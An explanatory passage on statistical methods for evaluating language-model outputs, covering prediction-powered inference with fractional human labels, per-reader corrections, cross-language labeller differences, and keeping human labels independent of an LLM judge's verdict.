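When readers disagree because a response has several reasonable readings, the researcher can estimate the average share of readers who see the value in it. Prediction-powered inference allows this because the human label can be a fraction, such as two readers out of three. A single label from a randomly chosen reader also works, since differences between readers then add noise but no bias. With 600 labels, labelling 600 responses once each is usually more precise than labelling 200 responses three times each. Some responses still need two readers so that the researcher can measure agreement,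 and the panel has to be large enough that one strict reader doesn't shift the result.

A researcher can also repeat the correction with each reader's labels separately. If a strict reader's labels give rates of 35% and 41% for two models and a lenient reader's give 45% and 51%, the readers disagree about the level but agree on the 6-point gap. If the gap changes sign from one reader to another, more machine labels will not settle which model has the higher rate.

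Comparisons between languages are harder to correct, because different people usually label each language. If Hindi readers apply the label "warmth" more readily than Russian readers do, correcting each language's labels to match its own readers' judgements will include that difference in the result. Researchers can estimate the size of the difference by having bilingual readers label responses in both languages.

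The human labels also have to be independent of the machine's. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed people the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls them toward it. Labels collected that way make the machine labeller look more accurate than it is, so the correction comes out too small. Even when the verdict is hidden, the correction does not remove errors from the profile that people and the machine labeller share, such as mistaking exclamation marks for warmth.
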